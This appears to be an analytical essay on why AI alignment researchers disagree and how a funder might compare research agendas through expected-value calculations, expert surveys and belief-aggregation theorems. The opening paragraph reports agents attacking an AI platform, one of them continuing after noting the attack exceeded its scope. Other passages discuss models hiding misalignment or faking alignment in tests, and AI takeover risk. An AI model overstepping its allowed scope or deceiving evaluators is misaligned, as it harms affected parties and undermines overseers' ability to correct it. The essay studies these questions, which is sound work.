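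The commenter is right that smooth progress doesn't guarantee a harmless warning, but it helps if dangerous failures have milder precursors, because developers can then learn from a slightly weaker model that tried the same thing and failed. Hubinger reports that some current models try to hide their misalignment but do it badly. A more serious case came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recounts that one agent stated that the attack was outside its intended scope, but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Optimists can point out that the failure left a readable record and that people survived it. Pessimists can reply that the agents did not stop themselves and that a more capable system might leave no such record.

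### Checking the work and doing the theory

When people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, they can correct the model and check again. Hubinger worries that they will lose this feedback once the work is too complex for them to judge. He has more hope for interpretability, because a more capable model may be better at pretending to be aligned during a test, but it isn't clearly better at doing so without thinking about the pretense.

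Leike thinks people will be able to check the work that matters most, because a human-level automated researcher would be working on alignment, which is alignment researchers' own field. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and Kraus reports that in the book's online supplement they claim people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. They also expect any AI capable of finding a solution to be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. Kraus calls the claim about checking rather bold and finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will be both useful and safe enough to help.

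A comment on *Alignment is not solved* raises a different problem. Science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model do most alignment research, they may all make the same subtle errors of judgement, which would affect every step of the work, from the structure of the code to the choice of what to plot. People might then be unable to check enough of the results, even if they were competent to judge any single one.

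Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, takes a position between Leike's optimism and the book's pessimism. He told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but that a lot "starts breaking down" with systems far beyond human ability. So people may be able to check work slightly beyond their own ability but not far beyond it, and an agenda that depends on such checking would be valuable only for systems whose work people can still check.

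If checking fails at some level of capability, developers would benefit from having a theory before they reach that level. Anthropic doubts armchair theory and cites an example from AI's history. Researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck on poor solutions and fail to learn, but they were surprised by how easily people can fool working networks with specially made inputs. The company also thinks that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models.

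The opposing case is that researchers can get some results before the system exists. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay from before the current debate, describes John Wentworth's selection theorems. Wentworth specifies an environment and a selection pressure, such as natural selection, and proves what kind of agent will result. Alex Turner and other researchers have used this approach to show that any alignment method must deal with power-seeking in certain domains. But a theorem about an idealised environment may not apply to the real one, and the essay points out that nobody can test whether it does without the real system.

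Proofs about the limits of alignment require less knowledge of future systems because they can apply to systems nobody has built. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites results showing that, for sufficiently general computing systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system meets a given alignment requirement. These results concern the worst case, so they leave open whether developers could verify a particular system designed to be easy to verify.

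This dispute matters most for people who want to halt AI development. In 2026, MIRI called for stopping it altogether until someone solves alignment. If researchers can solve alignment only by studying more capable systems, the halt would never end, although MIRI might still prefer that to continued development. Hubinger favours a middle course, studying "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a particular kind of misalignment. He thinks researchers could already do this for the hidden goals that long tasks might produce, before those goals arise by accident.

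### How experts divide

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements bear closely on the dispute:

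| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
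| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people will always be able to switch it off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these clusters worldviews, but the beliefs that define them are mostly about what AI systems will be like and what people will be able to do about them. The groups barely differ on whether AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation, but they differ much more on whether people could turn such a system off.

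The survey's one statement about moral value was that some present or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about. About 57 per cent of respondents agreed, and Field found that this belief had little correlation with the others. This suggests that the division isn't mainly moral, although one statement about AI welfare covers very little of what people value. The survey had no question about how much risk people would accept. It did include one about when they would like AI that surpasses the best human scientists to be built, and the answers correlated strongly with how serious they thought the risk was.

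Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to their premises. Of the participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it. Reading a short text also changed participants' views little, whichever text Field gave them.

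The survey provides very little evidence about rival alignment agendas. About 10 per cent of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered these questions. Field published the results in February 2025, before much of the progress and several of the incidents that people now argue about. The survey mainly shows how AI experts disagree about whether there is a serious problem, but supporters of rival agendas usually agree that there is one.

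A much larger survey has the same limitation. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents answered 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited but declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear such risks. AI Impacts' *FAQ* shows that the 5 per cent median would not change even if everyone who dropped out midway had been among the least concerned. That calculation leaves out people who, like Dietterich, never took part. The figure also combines beliefs about hidden goals, early warnings and oversight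 into one number, so it can't show which of them people disagree about.

### Sorting the disagreements

Perfect information would settle all five propositions. People disagree about method because they don't yet have that information and interpret the available evidence differently.

| Disputed question | Fact that would settle it | Dispute about method for now |
|---|---|---|
| Do current methods carry over? | How they perform on far more capable systems | How much tests on weaker systems count |
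| Does training produce hidden goals? | What such systems pursue when they can no longer be stopped | Whether good behaviour in a test is evidence of good goals |
| Will failures show early? | The order in which mild and severe failures occur | Whether smooth progress so far is a guide to the first failure nobody survives |
| Can people check the work? | How often they approve flawed work | How to measure this when nobody knows the right answer |
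| Can theory come first? | Whether its predictions hold for the real systems | How much a proof about an idealised system counts |

According to *Disagreements about Alignment*, perhaps the biggest barrier to agreement is the question of how much weight to give tests on weaker systems. The most optimistic researchers think that aligning weaker systems shows how to align stronger ones, while the most pessimistic think success on weaker systems is no evidence at all. Field connects a similar divide to researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between people with an engineering approach, who start from problems in existing systems, and people with a philosophical approach, who reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for today's models.

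Much of this can be restated as a disagreement about probabilities. Suppose a funder thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and current models then pass every safety test. If models were certain to pass in the easy case and had a 10 per cent chance of passing in the hard case, the funder's credence that alignment is easy should rise from 50 to 91 per cent. But if hard-to-align models would pass just as reliably, because they can make themselves look safe, it should stay at 50. The optimist and the pessimist can use the same rule for updating their beliefs and disagree only about how likely hard-to-align models are to pass. Somebody who refuses to put a number on that chance has a deeper disagreement about method, which this calculation can't represent.

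People also disagree about who has to prove their case. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that most machine learning researchers are not confident that AI will go well, but treat a good outcome as the default and would need overwhelming evidence to change course. Anthropic instead says people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. An expected value calculation has no such default, so a funder would have to translate either attitude into a credence or the value of an outcome.

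Moral disagreement plays a smaller part in these five disputes. Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that he considers the hard parts "much more technical than moral", because aiming a very capable system at anything seems harder than deciding where to aim it. *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, defines the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. Leike, Hubinger and most people who expect alignment to be easy could accept that goal.

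This agreement depends on keeping the goal modest. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that human values conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. It also warns against calling a system misaligned just because something bad happened later. If an AI had invented the design behind today's language models in 2000, its developers might reasonably have been pleased, and harm the design caused decades later would not show that the AI had departed from their intentions. The five propositions therefore have definite answers only if people decide in advance what counts as a failure. This is much easier when the goal is to avoid a catastrophe than when it is to serve humanity's values. Two people who knew exactly what a method would achieve could still disagree about whether it served those values.

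### How much risk is acceptable

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes safe AI is possible, but he said in December 2025 that companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and his company continues to build advanced systems. He and Russell may disagree about what would happen if one company stopped, but even if they agreed, they could set different limits on acceptable risk.

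A simple calculation shows what such a limit depends on. Let r be the probability that building a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, G the value gained if it goes well and L the value lost if it does not, both compared with not building it. Building it has a positive expected value if (1 − r) × G > r × L, or equivalently if L/G < (1 − r)/r.

- At a risk of 5 per cent, building is worthwhile if the loss is less than 19 times the gain.
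- At a risk of 25 per cent, it is worthwhile if the loss is less than 3 times the gain.
- At a risk of 99.5 per cent, it is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 199 times the loss.

The ratio L/G is partly moral, since it depends on how much weight people give to future generations compared with those who might benefit soon. It is also partly factual, because much of the gain might still be available to people who waited. Someone who thinks the loss would be ten times the gain should build at a 5 per cent risk and refuse at 25 per cent, so their decision depends on the facts. Someone who thinks it would be a million times the gain should refuse in both cases. Almost anyone would refuse at 99.5 per cent, the chance Yudkowsky once gave a journalist of being killed by AI, so he doesn't need unusual values to want a halt.

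The perfect-information test doesn't detect this difference, which matters because people have to decide whether to build a system before they know whether it would cause a catastrophe. If everyone knew, r would be either 0 or 1, and almost nobody would argue for building a system that was certain to cause a catastrophe.

Disagreement about how much risk is acceptable could explain much of the dispute about halting AI development and funding campaigns and treaties to halt it, particularly among people who put the risk between a few per cent and 25 per cent. It explains much less of the dispute about technical research. Suppose one grant would lower the risk of catastrophe from 25 to 15 per cent, and another has a 1 per cent chance of almost eliminating the risk and otherwise does nothing. The first grant lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, and the second by about a quarter of a point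 on average. If developers will go ahead regardless, the first grant is better, however bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits of AI. Someone who accepts only a very small risk might prefer the second grant if regulators would block every system above that limit, because only the second grant could then lead to a system that anyone was allowed to use. Whether regulators would do that is another factual question.

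## Comparing agendas on one scale: a worked calculation

Those two grants were easy to compare because both changed the same quantity, the risk of catastrophe. A funder can compare whole agendas in the same way, by asking how many percentage points of catastrophe risk another $10 million for each would remove. The answer depends on how hard alignment is, so the funder estimates it separately for each difficulty hypothesis and then takes an average weighted by credence:

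V(A) = Σ p(h) × e(A, h)

Here h runs over the difficulty hypotheses, p(h) is the credence in h, and e(A, h) is the number of percentage points of risk that agenda A would remove if h were true. This is the same formula as in the village well example, with risk removed in place of households supplied.

### An optimist and a pessimist

Suppose alignment is easy, intermediate or hard, roughly as in Anthropic's three scenarios. The effects below are made up, so they aren't evidence of what any real agenda achieves.

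| Points of risk removed per $10 million | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving current methods | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Theory | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

An optimist has a credence of 30 per cent in the easy world, 50 per cent in the intermediate one and 20 per cent in the hard one. A pessimist's credences are 5, 25 and 70 per cent. Both accept the table of effects. For the optimist, improving current methods has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.23 percentage points. The other sums work the same way:

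| Expected value | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Improving current methods | 0.23 | 0.105 |
| Interpretability | 0.19 | 0.215 |
| Theory | 0.145 | 0.4325 |

The optimist would fund current methods first and theory last, and the pessimist would do the opposite. But they mean the same thing by a percentage point. If the optimist used the pessimist's credences, she would get exactly the pessimist's figures.

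Changing the unit would not change either ranking. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe here is also existential, one percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, and the optimist's three figures become 2,300, 1,900 and 1,450. The conversion also gives a rough idea of how generous the imaginary effects are. In one of the post's models, which are described there as "extremely naive and simple", one more career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms. Matching the optimist's figure for current methods would take about 47 such careers, and $10 million would provide only about $213,000 for each.

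### Reversals from credences and reversals from units

In the example of the chickens and the humans, changing the unit reversed the ranking even though the credences stayed fixed. The optimist and the pessimist use the same unit and disagree because their credences differ. A funder can tell which kind of reversal it faces by changing one thing at a time. If the ranking changes when the funder adopts someone else's credences and keeps the unit, the dispute is about probabilities. If it changes when the funder switches only the unit, the options have no settled scale.

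A careless choice of unit can produce the second kind of reversal even in a factual dispute. Suppose someone rules out the easy world and thinks the other two are equally likely. If she measures theory against interpretability, theory is a sixth as good in the intermediate world and three times as good in the hard world, so on average it looks 1.58 times as good. If she measures interpretability against theory, it is six times as good in the intermediate world and a third as good in the hard world, so on average it looks 3.17 times as good. Her unit changes between worlds, since $10 million of interpretability research removes 0.3 percentage points in the intermediate world and 0.2 in the hard world. Ackermans (2025), who analyses the two envelopes puzzle with modern probability theory, traces one group of paradoxical arguments to ignoring such changes in the unit. She can avoid the problem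 by measuring both agendas in percentage points, which makes theory worth 0.325 and interpretability 0.25, but a funder choosing between chickens and humans has no such agreed unit.

Funders could easily make the yardstick mistake with costs. In the table, removing one percentage point by improving current methods costs $100 million in the easy world and $25 million in the intermediate one, and no sum of money would do it in the hard one. If funders with any credence in the hard world averaged these costs, they would get infinity and dismiss the agenda. The optimist should first average the points that a fixed sum would remove in each world, then calculate the cost per point, which is about $43 million.

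### Why the likeliest hypothesis need not decide

The best agenda to fund may not be the one that works best under the likeliest hypothesis. Consider a third person, with credences of 60 per cent in the easy world, 10 per cent in the intermediate one and 30 per cent in the hard one. For her, improving current methods is worth 0.10 points, interpretability 0.09 and theory 0.185. She should fund theory, even though she thinks alignment is probably easy and theory would then achieve nothing. Catastrophes are rare in the easy world whatever she does, so no agenda can prevent many of them there.

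Similar reasoning led Anthropic to expect safety research to matter most in its intermediate scenarios. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by political will instead of difficulty, and also recommends working mainly on the middle. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and 75 per cent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. Greenblatt would concentrate on two plans between these extremes, one in which a company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work, and another in which a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

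Another LessWrong post, *continue working on hard alignment don't give up*, uses the same formula. It multiplies the probability that alignment is hard by the value one can get in that case, and compares the result with the same product for the easy case. The post objects to people who "play their outs" by acting as if alignment were easy because they think everyone is doomed otherwise. Whether they are right depends on how much each agenda helps in the hard world, shown in the last column of the table. If no agenda had any effect there, the pessimist's figures would be 0.105 for current methods, 0.075 for interpretability and 0.0125 for theory. She would fund the same agenda as the optimist, though she would still believe that alignment is probably hard. But by her credences, theory has to remove only a little over 0.13 points in the hard world to beat current methods.

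The post argues for carrying on because hard alignment is likely enough and its author's plan for it is workable enough. One commenter replied that we don't seem to live in a world where alignment is hard, which disputes a credence in the formula. The formula also includes the plan's effect, which someone who thought the plan hopeless would dispute.

The effects in the table must be marginal, meaning what the next $10 million adds. Dividing a field's total achievement by its size usually gives a higher figure. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* corrected an estimate calculated this way. The estimate gave alignment researchers a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work matters, and divided that chance equally among them. The commenter expected 500 researchers to have much more than half the chance of 1,000. Suppose that 500 researchers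 have a 7 per cent chance and 1,000 have a 10 per cent chance. The larger field averages 0.01 percentage points per person, but the second 500 add only 0.006 points each. An agenda that has already achieved a great deal may therefore be a poor use of new money.

A marginal effect can also be negative. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* advises against starting a career in the field without a theory of why past safety work did harm and a way to avoid doing more. Anthropic says people in AI safety often argue over whether developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also makes models more profitable, "really" was safety research. The company believes it was. Suppose improving current methods sped up development and so added 0.3 points of risk in the hard world. The optimist's figure would fall from 0.23 to 0.17, and she would fund interpretability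 instead.

### What the calculation takes for granted

So far everyone has meant the same thing by "catastrophe". Suppose instead that supporters of current methods also count a permanent dictatorship run by people who control obedient AI, while interpretability researchers count only a takeover by AI itself. The optimist's 0.23 points for current methods might then combine 0.13 points of takeover risk with 0.10 points of dictatorship risk. That total would not be comparable with interpretability's 0.19 points, which cover only takeover risk.

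She can repair the comparison by listing the outcomes separately and deciding how bad each one is. If a dictatorship is w times as bad as a takeover, current methods are worth 0.13 + 0.10w, which exceeds 0.19 when w is greater than 0.6. Two people with the same credences about AI might choose values of w on opposite sides of 0.6, and no discovery about alignment would settle who was right.

If she is uncertain about w, the ranking can again depend on the unit. Suppose the optimist thinks a dictatorship is equally likely to be ten times as bad as a takeover or a tenth as bad. If she sets the badness of a takeover at 1, a dictatorship averages 5.05, and current methods win by about 0.64 to 0.19. If she sets the badness of a dictatorship at 1, a takeover averages 5.05, and interpretability wins by about 0.96 to 0.76. Comparing agendas whose supporters define success differently for moral reasons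 can thus raise the same difficulty as comparing grants for chickens and humans. A funder can avoid it by comparing agendas only on takeover risk, but would then ignore whatever else they achieve.

The parties also need to measure risk over the same period. Research that delayed a catastrophe from 2040 to 2060 would reduce the risk of catastrophe before 2050 but not the risk before 2100.

The hypotheses must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility the funder takes seriously. Some omissions do not change the ranking. If the optimist added the hypothesis that no research makes any difference, gave it a 20 per cent chance, and scaled down her other credences proportionally, all three of her figures would fall by a fifth. Current methods would still come first, although alignment research as a whole would look worse beside other causes.

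Leaving out time is a more serious problem. Theory may take years to produce anything useful, and Greenblatt's plans range from ten years of preparation to almost none. Suppose that in the hard world theory removes 0.6 points if developers wait ten years for it, and nothing otherwise. If the pessimist puts the chance of such a wait at 20 per cent, theory's average effect in the hard world falls to 0.12 points. Its expected value then falls from 0.4325 to 0.0965, which moves it from first place to last. Her view of how hard alignment is hasn't changed; the ranking changes because of her doubt about what governments and companies will do, which is also a factual question.

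### Comparable in principle, estimated badly

The evidence for filling in the table is poor. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways of estimating what money achieves in this area, and rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. It rates estimating the reduction in risk directly as feasible "with effort", but recommends it only as a "maybe". It is more positive about measuring intermediate outputs.

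The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, used "quality-adjusted research years" to compare three programmes for machine learning professionals (a prize competition, a workshop and a social event) with directly funding a researcher. It intended the results to support decisions, not determine them. The unit is useful within one agenda but unreliable between agendas, because the same amount of research can remove different amounts of risk in different worlds. In the table, a given amount of theoretical research removes twelve times as much risk in the hard world as in the intermediate one. A funder would need figures like these to convert research years into reductions in risk.

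A comparison can be informative even when its inputs are guesses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that needs more computing power for safety research and can take it from customers or from research on more capable systems. Gan compares both options on one scale, the value of the services that customers lose. In one set of results, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive while the company develops its most advanced systems, and the company does more of the extra safety work early. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent if the danger is high, and from 25 to 14 per cent if it is lower.

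In both cases, the result is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The condition that determines which source of computing power is cheaper also stays the same, so people who accept the model could agree on which source to use even if their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of three. Gan presents the figures as risk judgements within a scenario, not as estimates of the real probability of catastrophe.

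The estimates need to be more accurate when the options are closer together. The pessimist would still put theory first if its effect in the hard world were 0.29 points instead of 0.6. The optimist has less room for error, since she would switch to interpretability if its effect in the intermediate world were above 0.38 points instead of 0.3. Even a very wide range of estimates can support a conclusion. The economist Charles Jones calculated that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP on reducing AI risk, or more than $310 billion a year, and more than 20 per cent in some scenarios (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He couldn't say which figure was right, but all of them were far above current spending.

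Poor estimates also bias the choice, because a funder who picks the agenda with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. The risk is greatest for agendas with the least evidence, which in the example probably means theory. The usual correction is to move uncertain estimates towards a more typical figure before comparing them, which keeps them on the common scale.

Sempere, in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers the possibility that buckets are an attempt to approximate expected value when relative values are hard to estimate. He regards estimation as fairly advanced in global health but "very rudimentary" for speculative work on the long-term future. He would respond to this difficulty by improving the estimates, which he thought would cost under $10 million, a small sum for a funder with tens of billions. He also points out that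 fixed budgets themselves imply exchange rates. If a funder makes a grant from its theory bucket that removes 0.05 points, and rejects an equally expensive interpretability grant that would remove 0.2, it gives up 0.15 points even if it never compares the two.

The charge of philosophical incommensurability fails if the agendas can be compared on one scale, even if the estimates are poor. An entry in the table can be badly wrong only if there is a correct figure, so bad estimates don't show that the agendas are incommensurable. Buckets also require guesses, because somebody has to decide how large each one should be, and any defence of those sizes will draw on the same credences and effects.

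Practical incommensurability is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether anyone can use the scale. The estimates must at least be informative enough to rank some of the options, and supporters of rival agendas must be able to accept the funder's method of estimating as fair. This was easy in the example because the optimist and the pessimist agreed on every effect. Real researchers would disagree about the effects too, and a funder would still have to decide whose credences to use.

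## Combining the credences of people who share a goal

A funder who doesn't want to choose between the optimist and the pessimist could give each a $10 million budget. The optimist would fund current methods and the pessimist would fund theory. The optimist expects the two grants together to remove 0.375 percentage points of risk, 0.23 from her own and 0.145 from the pessimist's. The pessimist expects them to remove 0.5375 points. Each counts both grants because she wants less risk, regardless of whose money removes it.

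Separate budgets can leave both the optimist and the pessimist worse off by their own standards. If interpretability removed 0.3 points in the hard world, instead of the 0.2 in the table of effects, the optimist would expect 0.21 points from $10 million of interpretability research and the pessimist 0.285, making it the second choice of both. If they put all $20 million into it, and the second half achieved as much as the first, the optimist would expect 0.42 points instead of 0.375, and the pessimist 0.57 instead of 0.5375. But if each controls her own half, each will be tempted to move it back to her favourite agenda.

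### Averaging expected values and averaging credences

The funder can avoid this by choosing for both camps at once. It weights the optimist's expected values by w and the pessimist's by 1 − w, then picks the agenda with the highest weighted sum. Below, p₁(h) and p₂(h) are the two camps' credences in hypothesis h, and e(A, h) is agenda A's effect, as before.

1. The weighted sum for agenda A is w × Σ p₁(h) × e(A, h) + (1 − w) × Σ p₂(h) × e(A, h).
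2. Both camps use the same effects, so the funder can collect the terms for each hypothesis: Σ [w × p₁(h) + (1 − w) × p₂(h)] × e(A, h).
3. The figures in square brackets are never negative, and over all the hypotheses they add up to w + (1 − w) = 1. They are therefore a set of credences, namely the weighted average of the two camps' credences.

So maximising the weighted sum of the camps' expected values is the same as maximising expected value with their averaged credences. With equal weights, the averaged credences are 17.5 per cent for the easy world, 37.5 per cent for the intermediate one and 45 per cent for the hard one. In the original table of effects, this gives:

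| Expected value | Optimist | Pessimist | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving current methods | 0.23 | 0.105 | 0.1675 |
| Interpretability | 0.19 | 0.215 | 0.2025 |
| Theory | 0.145 | 0.4325 | 0.289 |

There is also a result in the other direction, from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which considers two parties who jointly own a machine and must agree on a plan for it. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for both of them. Critch proves that if the parties can also choose between plans at random, every Pareto optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected values. If the parties share a goal, that sum is the expected value under a weighted average of their credences. A single funder using some weighted average of the credences of two camps with the same goal could therefore achieve anything the camps could gain by bargaining.

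Splitting the money evenly between the camps differs from giving their credences equal weight. In the original table, without diminishing returns, current methods rank first if the optimist's weight is above about 0.79, and theory ranks first if it is below. Interpretability never ranks first. Giving each camp half the money is optimal only when current methods and theory tie, and then any other division between those two would be just as good.

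The proof assumes that the camps agree on the effects. If they don't, the funder has to include the effects in the hypotheses, for example by separating "hard, and theory removes 0.6 points" from "hard, and theory removes 0.1". Averaging the credences and the effects separately gives the wrong answer. Suppose the pessimist has a credence of 70 per cent in the hard world and thinks theory removes 0.6 points there, while the optimist's figures are 20 per cent and 0.1 points. If we ignore the other worlds, the pessimist expects theory to remove 0.42 points and the optimist expects it to remove 0.02, which averages to 0.22. Multiplying the average credence by the average effect gives only 0.45 × 0.35, or about 0.16.

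### When the goals differ as well

The funder can treat a disagreement about effects as a disagreement about facts, but it can't treat a disagreement about values that way. If the camps value outcomes differently, the two sums no longer share the factor e(A, h), and averaging the credences alone won't reproduce the total.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and being killed at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Even at 85 per cent, a duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, so both want to fight. But a duel leaves one man a winner and the other dead, so its average value to the two men is (1 − 5) / 2 = −2 whoever wins. A group that averaged its members' values and credences would therefore reject a duel that every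 member wanted.

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a group needn't respect this kind of agreement. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some would be glad to see the old way of life go, and expect the bridge to bring in goods and people that will end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious because people agree on the choice for conflicting reasons, and he thinks an international organisation should not use it to justify paying for the bridge.

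Supporters of rival agendas could agree in the same way. One might back a grant because she wants to speed up commercial AI and expects the grant to do so, while another might back it because he wants to slow commercial AI down and expects the grant to do that. A funder would learn very little from their joint support about whether the grant was good.

The conflict is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) require a group to form its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. The group must also adopt any belief that all its members share, and never choose an option when another would be better for everyone. They prove that the group can meet all these conditions only by taking its beliefs from a single member. Mongin describes a related theorem, in which requiring the group to respect its members'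 unanimous preferences leads to either a kind of dictatorship or a contradiction, depending on how strict the requirement is.

These results don't rule out combining the credences of people who share a goal. Mongin notes elsewhere that the contradiction doesn't arise if the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. People who want the same outcomes have identical utilities, and the three-step proof shows how to combine their credences. But the utilities must be identical, so two camps that both want to avoid catastrophe don't meet the condition if they disagree about how bad a dictatorship would be compared with an AI takeover.

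For people who differ in both values and beliefs, Gilboa and colleagues propose that the group respect unanimity only about options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. This weaker condition holds exactly when the group's values are a weighted combination of its members' values and its beliefs are a weighted combination of their beliefs. A group that follows this rule will sometimes overrule all its members, as it would with the duel. A funder whose camps differ in both goals and beliefs can still work with a single list, but the list may omit some grants that every camp supports.

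### Weights that follow predictions

Critch shows that in a Pareto optimal plan, each party's weight in the average is multiplied by the probability that party gave to what the machine observes. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist start with equal weights, and the pessimist gives a probability of 0.8 to researchers finding hidden goals in next year's models, while the optimist gives it 0.2. If researchers find them, the pessimist's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the optimist's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1. If researchers find none, the pessimist's weight is 0.2 and the optimist's is 0.8.

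This can change which agenda comes first. Both camps would probably also revise their views of how hard alignment is, but the figures here hold those views fixed to show the effect of the weights alone. If researchers find hidden goals, theory's expected value rises from 0.289 to 0.375 points. If they don't, current methods come first very narrowly, with 0.205 points against 0.2025 for theory.

If camps share a goal, giving more weight to the one that has predicted events better is ordinary learning, because a person with the averaged credences treats each camp's picture of the world as a hypothesis. But when the goals differ, the same rule also gives the better forecaster's goals more influence, even though forecasting well doesn't make anyone's goals better.

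Critch explains why the parties would accept this. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake evenly is worth 20 to each. If they agree instead that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, each expects the deal to be worth 27. This agreement is in effect a bet, and a machine that keeps fixed weights on their interests cannot carry it out.

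Alice and Bob both like this bet only because at least one of them is wrong. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) discount such deals for this reason. They accept trade based on different tastes, since tastes can't be mistaken, but trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody has made an error. They count a deal as an improvement only if some shared set of beliefs could justify it for everyone involved. The cake bet fails this test because Alice needs the chance of red to be above two thirds and Bob needs it to be below one third.

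Worldview buckets could make similar bets, in addition to deals that depend on differences in values. A catastrophic risk bucket that expects rapid AI progress could take extra money now from a global health bucket that doesn't, and promise to pay back more if progress stalls. Each side would expect to gain, which is possible only because their credences differ. Even two buckets with identical credences might make other wagers, either to insure each other against bad outcomes or to send more money to whichever turns out to be able to use it best.

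All these deals depend on the loser paying. If progress stalled, donors might lose interest in catastrophic risk and leave that bucket with little money, or its managers might decide that a new pandemic threat matters more than an old promise. A funder that holds both budgets can enforce the deal. But if both camps want the same outcome, that funder doesn't need a deal, because it can average their credences and update on what it observes, provided the evidence arrives in time.

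### Which average to use

The proof supports the arithmetic mean, which statisticians call linear pooling, but other pooling rules give very different answers when credences are far apart. If one camp's credence in the hard world is 0.1 per cent and the other's is 90 per cent, the arithmetic mean is about 45 per cent. The main alternative takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The camps' odds are about 0.001 and 9. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 0.095, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

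Suppose theory removes 0.6 points in the hard world and nothing elsewhere, and another agenda removes 0.1 points in every world. Theory is worth more than the other agenda under the arithmetic mean, at 0.27 points, but less under the geometric mean, at about 0.05. The choice of mean matters much less for the original optimist and pessimist, whose views are closer. Multiplying their credences in each world, taking square roots and rescaling gives 14, 42 and 44 per cent. Theory still comes first, with 0.285 points.

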